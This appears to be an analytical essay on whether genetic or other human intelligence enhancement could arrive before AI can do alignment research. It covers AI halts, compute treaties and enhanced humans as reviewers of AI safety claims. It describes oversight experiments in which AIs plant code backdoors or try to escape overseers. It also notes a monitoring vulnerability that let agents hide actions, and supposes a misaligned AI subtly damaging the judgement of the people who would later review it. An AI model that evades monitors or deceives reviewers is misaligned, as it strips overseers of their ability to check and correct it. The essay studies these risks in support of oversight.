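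In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by then. Smaller-scale research continued. Covering one pregnancy and a 20-year childhood would take about 180 six-week delays.

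Amodei wants more time than that, but far less than genetic enhancement needs. In his September essay, he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November essay, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely.

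In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a halt that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. The answer matters for enhancement because a halt long enough for children to grow up would have to be international.

Governments have agreed to much less than a halt. Amodei mentions a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that encourages AI companies to let in outside evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American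 dominance.

### Halts of two, ten and thirty years

If a halt stopped all progress towards expert-level AI from January 2027, and progress later resumed where it had left off, each of the three dates for expert-level automation would fall later by the length of the halt.

| Length of halt | Early date (end of 2027) becomes | Middle date (2031) becomes | Late date (2050) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
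| 2 years | End of 2029 | 2033 | 2052 |
| 10 years | End of 2037 | 2041 | 2060 |
| 30 years | End of 2057 | 2061 | 2080 |

A two-year halt would do almost nothing for enhancement, but it could help alignment by giving people time to study current models and improve their methods for checking AI-produced research.

A ten-year halt would be too short for genetic enhancement if AI were otherwise due to reach expert level on the early or middle date. If a strong method worked in 2035, the oldest children would be about one at the delayed early date and about five at the delayed middle date. Only an adult treatment could produce researchers that quickly, and developing one in time would probably take an enormous research programme. Delaying the late date by ten years would make a real difference, because the first strongly enhanced people would turn 20 in 2056, four years before AI reached expert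 level.

With a 30-year halt, those people would be adults on all three dates. Human brain emulation might also be available, if Schons is right that it could work by the late 2040s. But enhanced people would have only about a year to do research before AI caught up on the early date, and about five years on the middle date. If the strong method didn't work until 2045, they would be adults in time only on the late date.

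Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to need years or decades to solve alignment. If the researchers needed 20 years, as in Benson-Tilsen's detailed model, they would finish in about 2076. A halt to AI development starting in 2031 would therefore have to last about 45 years.

### Whether a long halt would hold

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that some past moratoriums on technology ended quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources), while others became indefinite bans. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing led to a 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground, and bans on human cloning have also lasted. The essay argues that an indefinite AI pause would probably do more harm than good, and it treats these lasting bans as a reason to prefer a brief pause.

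The same history is partly encouraging for enhancement, because a halt would have to last until the enhanced children grew up, and some bans have lasted for decades. But supporters of enhancement eventually want to build aligned superintelligence, so they need a halt that lasts for decades and then ends when someone has a sound solution, and none of the essay's examples had to do both.

AI would also be harder to ban than above-ground nuclear tests, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better algorithms have cut this requirement by a factor of three each year. It also estimates that developers have increased the computing power used in the largest training runs by 4.5 times a year, and that the two trends together make training about 13.5 times more effective each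 year.

If a treaty froze computing power but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the remaining wait would grow by a fixed factor:

wait with computing frozen = original wait × log(4.5 × 3) ÷ log(3) ≈ original wait × 2.4

The freeze would delay an AI that is five years away by only seven years, to about 12 years from now. To keep that AI out of reach for 30 years, the treaty would also have to slow algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.5. Algorithmic progress might slow anyway if researchers had less computing power for experiments, but hidden datacentres would weaken the treaty. A halt long enough for genetic enhancement would therefore have to restrict research as well as training, as Scher proposes, although limits on research are harder to enforce.

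When the halt begins matters too. Some people want to wait until AI reaches human level, because they don't expect it to be catastrophically dangerous before then and hope it will help with safety research. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that waiting would make a pause harder to achieve. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake hard later. To give enhancement time to work, a halt that began at human level would have to keep people from using existing AI researchers, possibly for 20 years or more.

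Enhancement might make a long halt easier to tolerate. Another commenter in the *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* discussion hopes that the prospect of many brilliant humans would give people an alternative vision to AGI. That could plausibly help sustain public support, but it would do little to stop a company or government that expected to win by breaking the ban.

### What AI could speed up in biology

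*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Its model requires combined human and AI research effort to grow at least 600-fold over ten years, and the essay raises this to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so these numbers leave plenty of room for error.

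However, the century of progress is an average across all fields. The essay predicts the fastest progress in subjects that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. It says there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none, so the forecast could be right without bringing enhancement much closer.

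Still, the essay gives good reasons to expect some help from AI. AI could find more in existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan the rest far more carefully. Human workers, and later robots, could run many of those experiments in parallel. Each enhancement route has some steps that these changes might speed up and others that take a fixed amount of time.

| Route | What AI might speed up | What would still take time |
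|---|---|---|
| Genetic methods | Predicting traits from DNA, designing edits, finding laboratory protocols for eggs and sperm | Pregnancy, 20 years of childhood and training, checking the first children's health |
| Adult gene editing | Choosing edits and designing ways to deliver them | Watching treated people for benefits and side effects |
| Brain implants | Designing electrodes and interpreting signals | Surgery, recovery and learning to use the new connections |
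| Neural transplants | Finding better ways to grow and place neurons | Waiting for neurons to mature and connect |
| Brain emulation | Tracing neurons in images and building the model | Preparing tissue, growing neurons for experiments and educating the emulation |

Even the steps on the left have limits. AI can't produce a reliable genetic score without the necessary data, and collecting new data requires people to take tests and give DNA samples. In an afternoon, AI might suggest a protocol for giving cells the right epigenetic state, but a laboratory would still have to grow the cells. It would probably also test the protocol on animals before trying it on people, and animals take time to breed and raise.

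According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, scientists have used Google DeepMind's AlphaFold to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that might have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. But a protein's structure doesn't show which combination of genetic variants makes a person better at philosophy, or whether a treatment has made someone's judgement worse. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence that AI can remove a particular bottleneck than that it can speed up a whole route to enhancement.

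Brain mapping illustrates how, once one step becomes much cheaper, the other steps limit further savings. In the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for a mouse brain, correcting the tracing by hand cost far more than the imaging. If Google's software cuts that work by a factor of 80, correction would cost about $90 million to $260 million, roughly as much as the imaging. Even tracing software that needed no correction could then reduce the combined cost by no more than about half.

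AI could speed up the invention of a genetic enhancement method, but not the 21 years that IVF, pregnancy, childhood and training would then take. Counting from the start of 2027, a method that worked in 2035 would take eight years to invent, for a total of 29 years. If AI made the invention ten times faster, the total would fall to about 22 years. For a harder method that would otherwise arrive in 2045, it would fall from 39 years to about 23. The harder method would then take only about a year longer than the easier one, but neither could produce enhanced 20-year-olds before about 2048.

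Faster biology could speed up adult treatments much more than methods that have to wait for children to grow up. In the earlier invented example, a good method took seven rounds of human trials at three years each, or 21 years. If AI designed treatments well enough to need only three rounds, the work would take nine years, even if doctors still watched each group for just as long.

### AI that can do biology but not alignment

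Most of this acceleration would come too late to change whether automated alignment research or human enhancement arrives first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* places the start of the century of progress after AI can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. That thinking includes conceptual alignment research, so expert-level automation of it would already have arrived, or nearly so. Genetically enhanced people would be ready at least 21 years after that, however fast AI did the biology.

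AI might become useful in biology well before it becomes good at conceptual alignment research. Biologists can check whether a cell has the right epigenetic marks, whether an embryo develops normally and whether a genetic score predicts differences between siblings. Developers can use such results to train AI and catch its mistakes, but conceptual alignment research has no comparable test. If AI improves fastest where people can check its work, it could speed up human enhancement while people still can't trust it with alignment.

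AI would have to transform biology long before it could do alignment research. A gap of nine years might be enough for the adult treatment in the example, but genetic enhancement would need more than two decades. A gap that long is hard to believe unless conceptual alignment research is far harder to automate than anything else, or governments deliberately hold general AI back.

Even with expert-level AI, enhanced people would still be needed if nobody could establish whether the AI's alignment research was sound. But developers would then have to not act on that research while the AI helped biologists enhance people. Faster biology would shorten this halt but wouldn't eliminate the need for it.

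It would also be risky to ask an AI that people don't trust with alignment to redesign human brains. Many of its mistakes would show up in tests on cells or animals, but a subtle effect on judgement might not appear until a treated person had been working for years, or a child had grown up. A misaligned AI would have a reason to cause such an effect, since the people affected would later decide whether to trust it. Biologists would need to understand each treatment well enough to rule this out, which could cancel some of the time saved.

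### Allowing AI in biology during a halt

Enhancement has the best chance of coming first if governments halt general AI but allow specialised systems for biology. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest that "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up enhancement. If such tools only doubled the speed of research, a strong genetic method would take four years to invent instead of eight, and the first people born through it would turn 20 after about 25 years instead of 29. If the method would otherwise have taken 18 years, the wait would fall from 39 years to 30.

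A treaty that permitted AI for biology would be easiest to enforce if it allowed only narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and can't plan an AI research project. But much of the acceleration that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts comes from general AI researchers that can read the literature, form hypotheses and plan experiments. Such systems could probably do AI research as well. As the permitted AI became more useful for biology, Scher's inspectors would find it harder to distinguish from the AI the treaty banned.

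Another approach is to restrict what people use an AI for. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule doesn't cover other research, so Anthropic could use a new model for biology immediately. A government could in principle extend the wait to decades. It would then have to make sure that nobody secretly used the model for AI research, stole it or trained a copy. An outsider would find this much harder to verify than whether a datacentre was running.

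OpenAI's latest proposal could also give enhancement a role. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company as saying that these limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow". If people became smarter, such a rule could allow smarter AI. But "human capabilities" could also mean what ordinary people can do with better tools, and a limit on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily stop AI from first matching top human experts at alignment research.

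Any version of this plan would also need governments to permit enhancement. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists various countries' moratoriums on human germline editing among its examples of lasting bans. Governments would have to relax those bans to allow enhancement by embryo editing during a halt, while imposing a new ban on AI.

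## Whether enhanced people could check AI-produced alignment claims

Even if AI does all the alignment research, someone has to judge whether to rely on the results. This may be the most useful job left for enhanced people. They would have to find serious mistakes in work that everyone else had accepted, but they wouldn't need to produce more ideas than thousands of AI agents.

### Judging and inventing

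People are useful as checkers partly because their mistakes differ from an AI's. Suppose AI reviewers miss 20% of serious errors and human reviewers miss 50%. If the errors each group misses are unrelated, 10% get past both. More capable people who missed only 25% would cut that to 5%. But if their 25% included everything the AI missed, 20% of errors would still get through, and the people would have added nothing. Enhanced reviewers therefore have to be very capable and also think differently from the AI.

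Judging an answer is also often easier than finding one. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of abstract logic puzzles by itself. When the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied an answer and a separate critique, Flash was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when it was given only a defence of the answer. It scored 14 points higher on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Across the experiments, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

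A judge can check a proposed puzzle answer against the puzzle's worked examples, but there is no similar check for a claim that ten studies show the next AI to be safe. Judging such a claim may be as hard as inventing, since a reviewer might need a new idea to see what the studies have overlooked.

Enhanced reviewers would make a difference only for claims that today's experts can't judge reliably but enhanced people could. Nobody knows how many of the important claims fall into this group.

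### Knowing when they are wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that supported their views. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident, even in unfamiliar fields. This would make them good reviewers, because their confidence in a safety claim would be evidence that the claim was true.

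Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity, which Einstein worked out from very little evidence, decades before satellite clocks showed the effects he predicted. Scientists often cling to a theory until experiments disprove it, but Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a human weakness that greater ability could overcome.

Two cases from the history of science make it harder to believe that overconfidence disappears as ability rises. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, the field that Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate self-deception, and Einstein spent much of his later life on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Neither case refutes a claim about people more able than Newton or Einstein.

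Benson-Tilsen suggests that this ability might help because knowledge can make a danger feel concrete, and he thinks people deceive themselves most easily about dangers that seem abstract or distant. For example, someone who understands how HIV spreads will pull away from a used needle, although the virus is invisible. An enhanced reviewer might react the same way to a subtle flaw in a safety argument. Benson-Tilsen presents this as a tendency, with exceptions.

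Ordinary people's confidence is informative but too high. Carro and colleagues asked human judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 ("extremely confident") after reading an AI debate. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or higher. A rating of 85 on this scale doesn't strictly mean an 85% chance of being right, but a quarter of these very confident judges were still wrong.

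People usually learn to correct overconfidence by finding out when they were wrong. Enhanced reviewers could practise on questions with known answers, but they would rarely get such feedback on the alignment claims that matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore relying on enhanced people to transfer good judgement from one kind of problem to another, much as developers hope an AI will.

### What greater ability would do about hidden errors

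Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers miss AI errors, and greater ability would help with some more than others.

In the earlier example of training, five flawed papers survived because reviewers couldn't spot their errors. If enhanced reviewers could spot three of the five, they would expose a serious problem. But if developers then trained the AI on these reviewers' verdicts, the two flawed papers they missed would remain, and the reviewers would see nothing wrong. Enhanced reviewers would be more valuable if their verdicts were kept out of training.

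Enhanced people might also be better at imagining how a non-human researcher could go wrong. But some AI mistakes involve clues that people don't perceive, such as wording that reveals who wrote a test. Another AI would probably find those clues more easily than any person, however intelligent.

Greater ability could be more useful when studies share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can depend on one another as a group even when no two seem related, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. Someone who could keep more of the evidence in mind at once might notice the shared assumption. But enhanced people would learn the field from the same papers as everyone else, so they might absorb the same assumption.

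The amount of research is a different kind of problem. If each of the 936 studies from the 12-week experiment with AI agents took two working days to review, keeping up would require about 31 full-time reviewers. Reviewers who worked three times as fast would reduce that to about 10, but a tenfold increase in the AI's output would then raise it to about 104.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight capacity depends on expertise, labour and monitoring tools, and enhancement would directly improve only expertise. Companies may also leave some of their capacity unused to save time or money.

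Brain emulations could in principle solve the labour problem, since a company could copy one good reviewer many times. At the earlier estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, a 16-hour review would cost about $320,000 to $1.3 million if the emulation worked at human speed. The copies would also tend to miss the same errors, as copies of an AI do.

People could review a small set of new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research, instead of reviewing all of it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent produce such a set, then testing whether a different agent can predict the original conclusions from it. This would help reviewers of any ability, although the new studies could repeat a mistake in the original research.

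Enhanced people would probably help most with arguments too difficult for today's experts, but this advantage would be temporary if AI kept improving. For example, if ordinary experts could follow the safety arguments for the next three generations of AI, enhanced reviewers might follow them for six. The extra generations would be worth a lot only if people used that time to develop a way to check safety claims without following every argument.

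### Experiments with stronger and weaker overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

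overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^(gap in game rating ÷ 400)]

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time, one rated 200 points below wins about 24%, and one with an equal rating wins 50%. The researchers also rated each model's general ability, based on which chatbot answers people prefer, and checked how much that ability improved skill at each game.

They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which each AI that passes inspection helps oversee a stronger one. The last column below shows the estimated chance that every step succeeds when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

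| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret hostile role | Overseers improve faster than the hidden player | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is right | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | Attackers improve faster than overseers | 10.0% |
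| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, the escaping AI stays about the same | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. More encouragingly, on most of the debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the coding game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more programs that worked. Their working programs were no better at fooling the overseer than those of weaker attackers.

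These results give some support for enhancing reviewers, but nobody can convert a 400-point gap into IQ points. All the players were AI models, and more capable models usually have more knowledge as well as better reasoning. The researchers also told the models to behave badly, so the games may not show how a model would act on its own goals.

Results with AI judges don't always predict how well people will judge. The judges in experiments by Carro and colleagues included ordinary people and small AI models, both far less capable than the debaters. Reading a debate raised the people's accuracy by 16 points but cut the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many of the people started with false beliefs and so had more room to improve.

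Neither study compared more able people with less able ones, and the human judges were all non-experts recruited online. Researchers could make this comparison now by giving people with a wide range of test scores the same AI-written research, containing known errors, and checking whether higher scorers found more of them. If they didn't, the case for enhanced reviewers would be much weaker. Even if they found many more, the trend might not continue to an IQ of 205.

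A judge's habits may matter as much as their ability. Elasky and colleagues found that how well a judge solved problems alone didn't predict whether debate would help. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. The finding is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. If it holds, reviewers could be taught to check claims far sooner than a new generation of enhanced people could be raised.

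The design of the review process can also keep a judge's ability from mattering. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that when two AI advisers agree on an answer, the judge will nearly always accept it. Under that assumption, a brilliant judge is little better than an average one when both advisers make the same mistake. Enhanced reviewers would be useful only if they had the time and authority to reject answers that all the AIs agreed on.

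### Whether they would arrive in time

Developers need a reliable check before handover. If handover follows soon after expert-level automation, it could come around 2028, 2031 or 2050 on the three forecasts used earlier. If a strong genetic method became available in 2035, the first people born through it would turn 20 in 2056, so they could only review the decision afterwards unless a halt delayed handover.

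A later review would be useful if the original mistake hadn't yet caused irreversible harm and people could still regain control. Engels and colleagues give a formula that helps show how likely this is. If each round of oversight has probability p of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose AI systems hand over to more capable successors twice a year from the start of 2028, which makes 56 handovers by the start of 2056. If each handover carries a 5% risk that people lose control, the chance that they are still in control by then is about 6%. With a 1% risk, it is about 57%. Enhanced reviewers would therefore probably have something left to review only if ordinary checks had already worked well for decades.

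Enhanced people might also be less independent of AI by the time they could check its claims. Children born in 2036 would probably grow up with AI tutors and learn alignment from papers written by AI, so they could absorb many of its assumptions. Keeping their judgement independent would require safeguards during their education, perhaps having some of them work through the main problems before reading the AI's answers.

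Adult treatments fit the timing better. Reviewing a handover decision might take only a few dozen people, so doctors could treat experienced alignment researchers instead of enhancing a whole generation. But such treatments are unlikely to be ready for a handover in 2028 or 2031.

### Checks that need no enhancement

Other ways to improve review are available much sooner. AI critics can already point out flaws for people to check, although they sometimes invent flaws. Adding AIs to a discussion may not help much. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A critic that gives reviewers a specific claim to test, such as that a particular input makes a program fail, is likely to be more useful than one that only offers an opinion. But if the critic shares the researcher's blind spots, it may not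 flag the most serious errors.

Formal proof avoids some of this problem because a computer can check every step, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read. Bowkis and colleagues classify proving a theorem as a "crisp" task, where success is verifiable, and deciding what a study implies as a fuzzy one. Proof therefore works only for alignment claims that someone can state mathematically.

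The alignment claims that matter most are difficult to prove formally. To prove that an AI will reliably pursue what its users intend, someone would have to define those intentions precisely and describe how the AI's calculations affect the outside world. A proof could show that debate favours the truth if judges behave in a certain way, but only experiments could show whether real judges do. Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what the developers think it means. This takes much less reading than checking the whole proof, so a few exceptionally able people could be very useful.

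Independent evaluators address a different weakness. Developers review their own work and have commercial reasons to approve it. CNA reported in October 2026 on a three-week trial in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal systems. With good access, these two unenhanced people found several serious vulnerabilities that OpenAI's own staff had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

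The trial also shows how much such checks depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. Smarter evaluators would have faced the same restrictions. However, a security vulnerability is easier to demonstrate than a mistake in a theory of alignment, so the trial is weaker evidence on whether ordinary experts can check conceptual research.

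Developers could also train many more reviewers. In Anthropic's comparison with AI agents, its human researchers cost $150 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 full-time reviewers would cost about $300 million a year. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that developing a strong genetic method would cost $200 million to $1 billion, which would pay the reviewers for eight months to just over three years. The reviewers could start this decade, but finding that many qualified people would be hard, and hiring them away from research would slow other safety work.

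Bowkis and colleagues think developers could improve judgements by choosing and training judges carefully, and by requiring agents to point out their most important decisions. Another option is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate opinions, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their own. But Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to be insufficient because human judgement is "fundamentally limited". They propose better oversight methods in response, but the same limit is also the best argument for enhancement. If thousands of well-trained experts with good tools and full access would still miss the decisive errors, only a different kind of reviewer could find them.

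### Trusting the enhanced reviewers

Some critics argue that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should also fear extremely intelligent people with ordinary human ambitions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI doesn't. They argue that the smartest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions. They add that enhanced people would need only enough intelligence to design an aligned superintelligence, which is far less than the superintelligence itself would have.

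This is a good reason to trust an enhanced person's motives more than an unfamiliar AI's. But the argument is strongest for what Yudkowsky and Soares call "modestly smarter" people, and an IQ of 205 would be far outside the observed range. An enhanced person whose thinking differs more from everyone else's might add more as a reviewer, but we can infer less about that person from experience with ordinary people.

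Even enhanced people with good motives could have poor judgement. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists the possible objection that other people would find it harder to tell when enhanced people were mistaken, lying or overconfident. Society might trust them too much, and they might be unusually good at gaining that trust. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they could also make the same mistakes and stop correcting one another.

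Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* gives one reason to want many enhanced people. Traits such as wisdom and sanity are probably harder to increase than intelligence, so they would have to arise by chance. For illustration, if one in 20 enhanced people had the right temperament for reviewing, a group of 100 would contain about five. Institutions would still need a way to identify them.

Experiments on group judgement suggest that enhanced reviewers should give their verdicts separately and work alongside other kinds of reviewer. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate they had read, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, outnumbered judges gave in 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong, so discussion favoured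 the truth. People may behave differently, but in human groups, too, a like-minded majority can win regardless of the evidence.

Emulations would be harder to trust than enhanced people. Faulty learning rules could slowly change an emulation's judgement, and whoever ran the emulation could alter it. A developer could also restart an emulated reviewer from a saved copy until it approved a new AI, then report only the approval. Benson-Tilsen calls emulation "very dangerous" in his *FAQ*, although he expects it would work.

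Developers could ask enhanced reviewers to find flaws rather than certify that an AI is safe, which would require less trust in the reviewers. Ordinary experts can often recognize and test a hidden assumption once someone has pointed it out. A false alarm would usually cause only a delay. But when an enhanced reviewer finds nothing wrong, other people can't easily tell whether the research is sound or the reviewer has missed something.

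Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. Enhanced reviewers could take the same test, and their success rate would show how far their approval could be trusted for errors of that kind. The test couldn't measure how often they missed errors that nobody thought to plant.
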